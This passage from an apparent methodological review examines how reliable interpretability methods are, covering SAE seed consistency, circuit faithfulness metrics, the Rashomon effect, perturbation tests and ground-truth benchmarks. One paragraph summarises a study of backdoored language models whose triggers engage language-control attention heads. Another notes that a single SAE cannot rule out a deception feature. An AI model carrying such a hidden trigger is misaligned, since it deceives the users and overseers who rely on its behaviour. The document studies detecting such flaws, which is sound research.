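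The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients for each activation, were the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found the older type, which penalises large coefficients, more stable than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The studies used different measures, and many entries in Song and colleagues' older-type SAEs were rarely active, which lowered the average consistency of those SAEs.

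### What recurrence across seeds supports

An entry that recurs in almost every run is probably not a product of the random start. Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that recurrence is not automatic. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries collapsed. Automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well, so they would have hidden the problem that reseeding detected.

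Recurrence doesn't rule out errors that every run shares. The 96 SAEs had the same training objective, architecture and text, so a bias in any of these could produce the same misleading entry in every SAE.

The results are more damaging to claims that a feature is absent. If one dictionary has no entry for deception, another seed might produce one. A researcher therefore can't use a single SAE to certify that a model has no dangerous features. Even with nine SAEs, about a third of entries remained unmatched.

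Dictionaries need to be compared directly, because SAEs with similarly good reconstruction can have different entries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data used to train SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 per cent of its entries closely matched the larger run's. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

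### Settings that change the question

A new seed leaves the estimand alone, but a new setting may not. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied tests of circuits. The usual test disables everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's behaviour on the task remains. For a model that has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the score is

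100 × (preference for the right name with only the circuit intact) / (preference in the full model),

where the preference is the logit difference between the two names.

An experimenter has to make six choices before running such a test:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to disable whole components, single connections between them, or complete paths from input to output
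- what to put in place of the original activation, such as zero, random noise, an average or the value from another prompt
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They report that seemingly insignificant changes can greatly alter a circuit's score.

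A circuit's score can depend on the value used to replace the components outside it. Suppose one such component always outputs g = 1, whatever the prompt, and the model's preference for the right name is 1 + 3g, which equals 4. Replacing g with its average over many prompts leaves the preference at 4, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. Replacing g with zero lowers the preference to 1, so the same circuit scores 25 per cent.

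Both scores are correct. Averaging removes only information that varies between prompts, so it tests whether the circuit can pick the right name when the rest of the model supplies its usual background. Zeroing also removes that background, so it tests whether the circuit can do the task alone. Miller and colleagues make this point when they say that a circuit's task depends on the ablation. Researchers can resolve this kind of disagreement by stating the replacement value as part of the claim.

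This defense doesn't work for other settings. If the claim is simply "these components complete the name", and reasonable settings lead to different components, the claim is too vague or the evidence too weak. Across Mahale's thousands of analyses of the same task in GPT-2 small, most pairs produced different written claims, which suggests that this can happen often.

### Sampling error and cutoffs

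*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from data. In its notation,

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ),

where Ŝ(e) is the estimated importance of component e, averaged over a sample of prompts, A is the procedure that selects components, and Λ is its settings, such as a threshold. The circuit C therefore depends on the prompts, the selection procedure and the threshold as well as on the model. The paper complains that researchers seldom report the uncertainty in a circuit.

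When a threshold decides which components belong to a circuit, small errors in estimating their importance can produce large differences between circuits. Suppose a component's true importance is 0.11, the threshold is 0.10, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The component is included 69 per cent of the time, so two researchers using different prompts agree about it with probability 0.69² + 0.31², or 57 per cent. With ten such components, the probability that they agree about all ten is below 1 per cent. Using four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and raise agreement on a single component to 73 per cent. More prompts would not resolve a disagreement caused by choosing different replacement values, because the researchers would be estimating different quantities.

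TopK SAEs have a similar cutoff. If k is 2 and three entries score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the first two are active. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.9, that entry's coefficient drops from 3.1 to zero and the third entry's jumps from zero to 3.0, even though the third score didn't change.

Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that in five public pairs of SAEs, setting one entry to zero changed which entries were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Attribution graphs, which use derivatives to predict how entries at one layer affect entries at the next, usually assume that the same entries stay active. On one pair, the median error of such a graph was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Applying the cutoff again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121.

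The cutoff also exaggerates differences between seeds. Li rewrote each entry of one SAE as a combination of entries from an SAE with another seed, and used these combinations to translate the second SAE's attribution graph into the entries of the first. The translation captured 85 per cent of the first SAE's graph, but only 47 per cent when the second graph kept just its active entries. Restoring the 10 per cent of inactive entries closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, so much of the apparent disagreement came from entries that had narrowly missed the cutoff.

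In a test on subject–verb agreement, Li's corrected graph predicted changes in the model's output less accurately than the ordinary graph, although it describes the SAE better. Its mean error was 0.285, against 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Jumps at the cutoff come partly from the SAE, and the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct largely cancels them in the model.

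### Many good models

Retraining changes the thing being explained. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

where L is a model's average error and f* is the best model of the chosen type.

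Correlated inputs make such sets large. Suppose x₁ is a defendant's number of past arrests and x₂ the number of past convictions, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Suppose also that some measure of later offending equals x₁ + x₂ plus random noise with a variance of 10. These three models are almost equally accurate:

| Model | Average squared error | Gradient |
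|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 10.0 | (1, 1) |
| 2x₁ | 10.1 | (2, 0) |
| 2x₂ | 10.1 | (0, 2) |

A small change in the training data could lead to any of them, and each gradient is an exact explanation of its own model.

Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin raised this problem in *Exploring the Cloud of Variable Importance for the Set of All Good Models* (2020), where one of their examples is predicting whether people will reoffend. A variable can be important to some accurate models and unimportant to others, or important only when another variable is not. You can't distinguish these cases by examining one model, so they propose mapping each variable's importance across all the accurate models.

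Whether a changed explanation matters depends on whether the claim is about the model or the world. One model can rely on arrests and another on convictions without contradiction. If a court uses the model 2x₁, an auditor needs to know that it ignores convictions, even if another model would not. But "arrests predict reoffending and convictions add nothing" is a claim about the world, and the model 2x₂ is a strong reason not to infer it from 2x₁. Thackshanaramana's finding that models with identical predictions can have different attributions is a problem for such claims.

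Agreement across the Rashomon set doesn't establish that a claim about the world is true either. If police arrest people more often in some neighbourhoods than in others for the same conduct, every accurate model may rely on neighbourhood, because all of them learned from the same records.

### Explanations after an update

People may also keep acting on a claim about a model after the model has changed. Meyer and colleagues describe a borrower who is correctly told that she was refused a loan mainly because of her low salary. She earns more and applies again, but the bank has since updated its model, and her credit score is now the main obstacle.

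Meyer and colleagues analyse what happens when a bank continues training an existing model on slightly different data. They measure the difference d between two datasets by pairing their records as closely as possible and adding up the distances. Under simplifying assumptions, and apart from a small constant, the model's weights change by at most

√(L × d / γ),

where L is how sharply the original model responds to its inputs and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. A second result limits the average change in the gradient to the change in the weights multiplied by a constant that is smaller for smoother models. These are upper limits, so they identify conditions that keep explanations stable without showing that other models must be unstable.

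In experiments on World Health Organization data about life expectancy, the average change in the gradient was 0.201 without weight decay, 0.122 with γ = 0.001 and 0.010 with γ = 0.01, and the models were similarly accurate. Weight decay could have caused part of this twentyfold drop by making the gradients themselves smaller, which would shrink any difference between them. But Meyer and colleagues report the same pattern in the list of top-ranked features, which would not change if every score shrank equally. A bank can therefore make its explanations last longer by choosing a different model from the Rashomon set, with little loss of accuracy.

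### When two models share an interpretation

A researcher needs to know how much an explanation tool varies between runs on the same model before attributing a changed explanation to retraining. Suppose two LIME runs on one model give the same top feature for 70 per cent of applicants, and a run on the old model and a run on the retrained model give the same top feature for 68 per cent. Retraining then accounts for very little of the disagreement.

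Comparing circuits is harder. Attention head 3 in one network has no special connection to head 3 in another, so two networks could carry out the same procedure with different components. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence from a sample:

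1. Make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect the task.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal representations into another's.
3. Check whether a variant of a model is closer to that same model or to the other one.
4. Repeat many times and let p be the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |2p − 1|. It is 1 when the models are indistinguishable (p = 0.5) and 0 when a model's own variants are always closer (p = 1).

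They first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six procedures they had written. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Networks with different sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with networks that used counting procedures, although all the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity can therefore reflect how similar two procedures are.

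On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, average congruity was at least 0.73 within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies had also found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The two findings are not fully independent, though, because Sun and Toneva made their variants by altering components that those studies had placed outside the circuit. If a study's ablation settings had made it miss an important component, some of the variants would not have implemented the original procedure. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high congruity, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

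They compared models of different sizes and families, not retrained copies of one model, but the method could also apply to copies. High congruity would give a researcher some reason to apply an explanation of the old copy to the new one, even if the two use different heads for the same computation, but it would not show that the explanation was right about the old copy.

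## Can a perturbation test count as an independent method?

Researchers usually call it a stability check when they rerun a tool on a reworded prompt, and triangulation when they use a different tool. Some definitions merge the two. FORRT's *Robustness (analyses)*, an entry in a glossary of research terms, defines robustness as support that persists under "perturbations" of the analysis, then rephrases this as applying different methods. If stability checks and triangulation differ only in degree, a perturbation test is a weak second method and enough of them could replace a strong one, but no number of them could if the difference is in kind.

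Karaca (2018), in *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness*, distinguishes the robustness of a result from the robustness of a procedure, meaning the procedure's capacity to keep performing its intended function. This suggests that the two senses differ in kind, since a procedure can work steadily and still give a wrong result. But two machine learning papers combine them, one in its definition of a robust explanation and the other in a rule for accepting circuits.

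### Hancox-Li's three reasons

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, calls an explanation robust if it can be reached in several ways that are at least partly independent. The definition adapts derivational robustness, and the paper takes from philosophers of science three reasons to treat robustness as a sign that a result is real:

- *Doubtful assumptions.* If several models reach the same result from different assumptions, the result doesn't depend on the differences between those assumptions.
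- *Errors in the data.* If a result survives a slight change to an input, it would also survive an error of that size in the input.
- *Errors in the method.* This is Wimsatt's argument that partly independent methods rarely all mislead us, because their probabilities of error multiply.

The first reason mainly supports agreement across methods, though it also covers a change of setting if the setting represents an assumption someone doubts. The second supports only stability under perturbation. A researcher applying it has to keep the method fixed, because otherwise a change in the explanation could come from the method rather than the input. The third supports only agreement and requires the researcher to change the method, so it needs a different experiment from the second.

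The third reason also depends on independence, which is hard to establish. Hancox-Li leaves open whether equally accurate models count as independent ways of reaching an explanation. The definition comes from Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that their argument needs a probabilistic independence that is unfeasible for models.

Hancox-Li's first example of a non-robust explanation is Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's finding that LIME and SHAP scores can change drastically after a small change to the input. This experiment ran one method on two inputs, although the paper introduces its examples as cases where multiple methods fail to produce the same explanation. It fits the definition only if LIME on the original input and LIME on the altered input count as two partly independent methods. But the two runs share every fault that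 LIME has. If both named debt as the main reason for a refused loan, the multiplication argument would add almost nothing to what one run had shown.

An explanation can also be unstable even when methods agree about it. The fire alarm reports the higher of two readings, so its gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between two neighbouring inputs. An engineer who nudged each sensor by hand would get the same scores as the gradient at both points. The explanation therefore fails the stability test even though it passes the agreement test.

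Hancox-Li does give separate grounds for distrusting unstable explanations. One is that data have finite precision, which is sound but repeats the second reason. Another is that we expect a model to process neighbouring inputs similarly, especially if they lead to the same output, but the alarm is an exception. Hancox-Li adds that we can't check against the model which of two conflicting explanations better describes its mechanics, because LIME and SHAP imitate only its inputs and outputs. But we can check which explanation better predicts the model's responses. Infidelity measures this.

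### Explanations of the model and of the world

Hancox-Li requires an explanation to be robust only to the extent that it is meant to reveal real patterns in the world. The requirement applies when a doctor uses a model's explanations to form hypotheses about a disease, or an engineer uses them to decide which data to collect for the next version of the model. It also applies to a person refused credit, who is likely to hear an explanation as a justification and would reasonably feel misled to learn that many other explanations would have served as well. It doesn't apply to someone who only wants to check that a model's arithmetic works as expected.

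This condition explains why Hancox-Li disagrees with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola about debugging. They thought an engineer could debug a model using unstable explanations. Hancox-Li agrees if debugging means only checking that the model behaves as its mathematics implies, but not if it includes making the model more accurate, because that requires knowing which patterns are real.

The condition is reasonable for stability under input changes, because a correct explanation of one model may have to change from one input to the next, as it does for the alarm. But the condition is too narrow for agreement. "This attention head carries sentiment" is a claim about one network rather than the world, yet agreement between two methods with independent errors still supports it, by the same calculation that supports a claim about molecules.

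### Long's acceptance rule

Long applies the word "triangulation" to a rule for accepting circuits in models that handle several languages. One of the paper's examples is translation into French, where the model has to choose between a masculine, feminine or gender-inclusive form. The claim under test is that some circuit carries the gender requirement. A researcher samples many interventions of four kinds:

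- *Necessity.* Disabling the circuit must lower the model's score on the task by at least a set amount.
- *Sufficiency.* Patching in the circuit's activations from a sentence with a different gender requirement must move the score in the predicted direction by at least a set amount.
- *Stability.* Patching in activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language must leave the score almost unchanged.
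- *Cue-only tests.* Patching a different circuit, one that tracks the language or script, must also leave the score almost unchanged.

If k of n sampled interventions give the required result, the estimated score is k/n. The researcher accepts the circuit if the score reaches a threshold η both overall and in each language. Suppose η is 0.75 and a circuit passes 46 of 50 tests in English, 44 of 50 in German and 30 of 50 in Spanish. Its overall score is 120/150, or 0.80, but its Spanish score is 0.60, so the researcher rejects it.

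A circuit that does nothing passes every stability test, because patching it changes nothing. If half the sampled interventions are stability and cue-only tests, such a circuit could score 0.5. Long therefore sets the threshold η so that only a small target share of placebo circuits would pass. These placebos are either random or chosen to predict something irrelevant, such as the language. With four equally common kinds of test, a circuit could fail every necessity test and still score 0.75, so η must also be above 0.75 if the circuit must pass some tests of each kind.

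Strict thresholds could also reject real circuits. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and strict necessity is hard to achieve when a behaviour has redundant pathways.

Long's paper proposes a protocol but doesn't apply the rule to any circuit. It lists the models and datasets to use, four existing methods to compare with, and the "expected outcomes". An abstract for a related workshop paper, *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, states the rule somewhat differently and also mentions no results. The claim that the rule filters out spurious circuits is therefore still a prediction.

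### Small changes that exclude a rival

Schupbach gives the best argument for counting perturbation tests as independent methods. On his account, a new test can be almost identical to the old one and still count if it rules out a rival explanation that remains plausible. Brown made such a change when he switched to other kinds of pollen.

Translation can also help test rival explanations of a circuit. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit that seems to carry the gender requirement in English sentences. The circuit might merely detect the word "she". If it has the same effect when the source sentence is Spanish and the word is "ella", that explanation becomes much less plausible.

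Long's version of the test is weaker than this, because it allows a different circuit for each language and uses learned maps to convert activations between languages. An English circuit that detects "she" and a Spanish one that detects "ella" could pass together if the map has learned that one corresponds to the other. Long fits the maps and runs the test on separate data, but a map that has learned this correspondence would still work on new sentences.

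An even smaller change can be useful. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) copies activations between prompts for different translation directions and compares three kinds of patch. The matched patch comes from the same item, the shuffled patch comes from a different item, and the averaged patch is the same for every item. If the matched patch works only because it carries a general signal, such as which language to produce, the shuffled and averaged patches should work about as well. All three use the same intervention at the same place, but comparing them tests this explanation, which more matched patches could not rule out.

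### Errors that recur in every language

The argument against counting a perturbation test as an independent method is that a fault in the method being tested can survive any change to the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe such a fault in distributed alignment search (DAS). The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found with DAS scored 109.8 per cent on their measure, while patching the whole state scores exactly 100 per cent, so one part of the state apparently has more effect than the whole state.

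Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole effect is 100 and one part contributes 109.8, the rest must contribute about −9.8. DAS's score of 109.8 therefore doesn't show that it has isolated sentiment especially well. DAS is usually trained to change the output as much as possible, so it tends to select a direction whose effect the rest of the state would normally counteract.

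On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Across six small models the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8, and the same excess appeared on almost all of their tasks. A researcher who reran DAS on new reviews or another model would therefore have kept finding it, and nothing suggests that translating the reviews would remove it. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz made a small change to the method, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of exceeding it.

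Long's translation maps are less exposed to this fault, since the researcher fits them to align activations rather than to produce a large effect. Dormant pathways are a more general problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching several directions at once doesn't avoid them, because a misleading direction can be combined with others that barely vary in the data.

### From perturbations to rivals

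Each change to an experiment can exclude some rivals and leaves others standing:

| Change | Rival it can exclude | Rival it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | The heat map is an accident of one exact set of pixel values | The method draws the image's outline whatever the model has learned |
| Paraphrase | The circuit responds to one wording or template | The circuit responds to something every paraphrase shares, such as the topic |
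| Translation | The circuit responds to the words or script of one language | Patching opens a dormant pathway |
| Another type of ablation | The result depends on the replacement value, such as zero | Every replacement disturbs the model in the same misleading way |
| Another family of methods | The result is a fault of interventions in general | Both methods used the same flawed dataset |

The rows run roughly from small changes to large ones, but a lower row doesn't always rule out everything a higher row does. For example, a probe and a patching experiment on the same English template could agree because of the template, and a paraphrase would test that better.

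Some work only partly belongs in the bottom row. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) studies concepts shared between languages by patching activations from one translation prompt into another. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a model's feed-forward layers, to support the existence of a shared multilingual space. The second paper groups dictionary entries by their descriptions, which patching doesn't involve. But it validates the groups by intervening on them, so a flaw in interventions could affect both studies.

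A failed test needs interpreting too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that circuits change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour, and raises the possibility that such circuits capture cues in the dataset rather than a concept. But some of the change is sampling error. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random circuits of the same size. An overlap of 0.5 between circuits from two paraphrases would therefore be unremarkable. That paper treats two prompt variants as possibly relying on different mechanisms only if each variant's circuit does worse on the other's prompts by more than the sampling error. Seven pairs of variants met this standard.

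Circuits can also differ when the computation is the same. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave models a copying task, in which the prompt A B C D … A B C should lead to D, and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99 per cent of their performance. The same tests detected a difference in small networks trained to follow two different rules, so the tests weren't simply insensitive.

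These results count against the claim that these exact connections do the copying, but not against the claim that the model copies rare and common tokens in the same way. A researcher has to decide which claim she is testing before she can say whether a perturbation changed the result.

### A criterion

A perturbation test supports a claim if someone can name a rival explanation that

1. accounts for the results so far,
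2. is plausible enough to worry about, and
3. predicts that the perturbation will change the result, when the claim predicts that it won't.

The result supports the claim only against that rival. Suppose a claim about a circuit has a probability of 0.4. The first rival, that the circuit detects English words, has 0.3. The second, that patching opens a dormant pathway, has 0.2, and other explanations share 0.1. If only the first rival predicts that the effect will vanish in French, and the effect persists, the claim's probability rises to 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. Repeating the test in Spanish, German, Greek and Italian leaves it at 0.57, because every remaining explanation predicts that the effect will persist. A single test that excludes the dormant pathway then raises it to 0.4/0.5, or 0.80.

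Treating the five languages as independent methods would give a very different answer. If each supported a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1, five supporting results would raise the claim's probability from 0.4 to above 0.9999.

So perturbations and new methods can both exclude rival explanations, differing only in degree, and a well-chosen perturbation can exclude more of them than a badly chosen second method. But the argument that probabilities of error multiply is separate, and it applies only where the errors are independent. Applying it to a series of perturbations is the sort of transfer Woodward warned about.

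In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a change of language is informative. The paper studies models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Patching identified a small set of attention heads that seem to control which language a model writes in. The triggers were associated with French and German, so a rival explanation was that planting them had created these heads. If so, Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, should involve different heads. The same heads appeared for all four languages, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the heads were not created for the triggered languages alone, although the heat maps were compared only by eye. Planting the triggers could still have changed how the models handle every language, and ruling that out would require testing a model without triggers.

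The toy network with activations (c, 0, c) and output 2a₂ + a₃ is a case where a change of language is uninformative. Suppose its activations depend only on a review's sentiment, whatever the language, and consider again the misleading direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. It passes the main tests in Long's rule:

- *Sufficiency.* Patching along u from a positive review into a negative one changes the output from −1 to 1.
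- *Necessity.* Removing the part of a positive review's activation along u turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1). The output falls from 1 to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.
- *Stability.* Two positive reviews in different languages have the same activations, so patching between them changes nothing.

All three results are the same in every language, even though the network doesn't use u. The rival dormant-pathway explanation predicts them all, so translating the reviews can't provide evidence against it. Comparing u with a patch of the whole state wouldn't expose the error either, because both change the output by 2. Patching units 1 and 2 separately would expose it, and the English reviews would be enough for that test.

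## Do stable or agreed explanations turn out correct when the answer is known?

Researchers can rarely check an explanation of a neural network against the truth, but they can build networks for which they know part of the truth. They have three main ways of doing this:

- *Planting.* They alter the training data so that the network has to learn a particular feature or behaviour.
- *Compiling.* They write a program and convert it into a network's weights, or train a network to follow the program step by step.
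- *Randomising.* They give the network random weights, so any claim that it has learned a mechanism must be false.

With planted and compiled networks, researchers can measure how often a method supports true claims and how often it supports false ones. With a random network, any claim that the network learned something is false, so a method that never supported any claim would pass every random-network test.

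### Planted features

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, worried about artefacts such as a timestamp that one hospital adds to its X-rays. To test whether heat maps would reveal such an artefact, they planted one:

1. Take images from two classes, keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original image can now be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time, which is 50 per cent if r = 0.5.
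2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a classifier. If its accuracy is well above that limit, it must be using the artefact.

With r = 0.5, almost all of a correct heat map's total score should fall in the altered region. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, and 70 per cent of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They explained the classifiers with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently placed close to 100 per cent of its score in the altered region. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69 per cent of its score there, compared with 40 per cent for a random map.

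The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence, even though a missing watermark was just as informative to the classifier. LIME alters parts of the image, which can hide a watermark but is unlikely to create one. Other methods that remove features probably have the same problem, so their agreement that an empty corner doesn't matter would be weak evidence.

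Attention scores can be fairly stable across training runs and badly wrong in all of them, as a test on beer reviews shows. Zhou and colleagues labelled reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. They trained a classifier 11 times and measured how much of its attention fell on the articles. Every run had over 97 per cent accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles, so the articles should have received nearly all the attention. They received 10.3 per cent on average, slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs.

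In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review were informative. They received an average of 15.9 per cent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run they received almost all of it, but this did not last when Zhou and colleagues retrained the classifier. Retrained models can often rely on different features, but these classifiers all had to use the same words to be so accurate, so the instability did indicate a fault.

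A planted feature provides a known answer only if the model has to use it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and models in which some features were supposed to matter more than others, and found that certain methods were more likely to score unimportant features highly. Zhou and colleagues object that a model can ignore either an object or its background when both predict the label. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this uncertainty with a fully synthetic test, but acknowledges that its settings may look primitive compared with real data and networks.

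### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, but these networks are unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic networks to carry out the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component and swapped activations between inputs during training. Swapping an assigned component had to change the output as the same swap would in the program, and swapping any other component had to leave the output unchanged. The collection contains 86 networks, one of which uses a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name.

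Even these answers depend somewhat on the type of intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing components outside the circuit with their averages had no effect, but replacing some of them with zero did. They accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

They tested five methods of circuit discovery on 16 of the networks. Each method ranked a network's connections by importance, and they scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random connection in the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one should score about 0.5. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), which intervenes on connections, beat subnetwork probing, which learns what components it can mask. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0004), and an ACDC score would beat a subnetwork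 probing score about 74 per cent of the time.

An earlier comparison had found little difference between the two methods, but it mostly judged them against circuits that researchers had found by hand. Agreement with an accepted explanation can therefore be a poor measure of accuracy. Gupta and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and a gradient-based method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They conclude that the gradient-based method is as good as ACDC, which is too strong because a test on only 16 networks could easily miss a real difference.

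Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared scores on a known circuit with the kind of score researchers use when they don't know the circuit. For a circuit C in a model N, they define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference between two answers and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. They measure f for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1. Lower is better, but a low distance doesn't guarantee that the circuit is right. These are some of the scores for the name-completion task:

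| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
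| Information flow routes (compares activations without intervening) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching had the best distance on GPT-2 but ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than random scores did. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done poorly because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. They also suggest that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

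The full results cover ten methods besides random scores, which makes 45 pairs. On GPT-2, the method with the better AUROC also has the better distance in 19 pairs and the worse distance in another 19, with seven ties. Without exact patching, the first count stays at 19 and the second falls to 10. On Qwen-2.5, the method with the better AUROC has the better distance in 32 pairs and the worse distance in 12. A good distance therefore seems to be some evidence of accuracy, but how much depends on the model. The comparison is indirect, because the AUROC comes from a separate, much smaller network.

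The two versions of attribution patching show one reason for the mismatch. Their AUROCs are close, but their distances on GPT-2 differ tenfold. Mueller and colleagues expected replacement values from another prompt to give better distances because the test also uses such values. An explanation can therefore agree with a test partly because both use the same kind of replacement value.

MIB also tests methods for locating a variable inside a model, such as the digit carried in an addition. It measures how often interventions on the model have the effect expected under an assumed algorithm. For the carried digit in Gemma-2, four methods had average scores between 31 and 33 per cent. We can't tell from their agreement whether the methods all missed the variable or the model doesn't carry digits the way the assumed algorithm does.

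*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community competition based on MIB in which some entries used agreement and stability to improve circuits. One entry averaged the scores of three variants of attribution patching. Its distance on the name task in GPT-2 was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for each variant alone. Another entry resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. It matched or beat the best baselines on several tasks but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best baseline. It also changed how it selected connections in two other ways, so the results don't isolate the benefit of stability. The paper reports no scores for either entry on the known circuit.

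### Random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes random networks as a control. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculates

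p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One test used a probe to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but its results at each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those on 100 random networks. The probes had passed tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine-tenths of the sentences and tests on the rest. A probe can therefore perform well on new sentences even when the network it reads has learned nothing.

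The control refutes claims about learning, but the information can still be present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether a probe could predict a place's location from the model Pythia-160M's representations of its name. The word representations that enter the first layer explained about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates. After passing through layers with random weights, they still explained about 38 per cent. The probe correctly detects geographic information there, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the layers computed it.

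Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can fail in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found features that seemed interpretable. A probe and an SAE could therefore agree that a network represents sentiment even though neither result depends on the network's training.

Stability did better in Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2, where far fewer SAE entries recurred across seeds. But an entry in a trained network could recur with every seed and still be described incorrectly, so reseeding wouldn't necessarily reveal the error.

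### Several explanations that pass the same test

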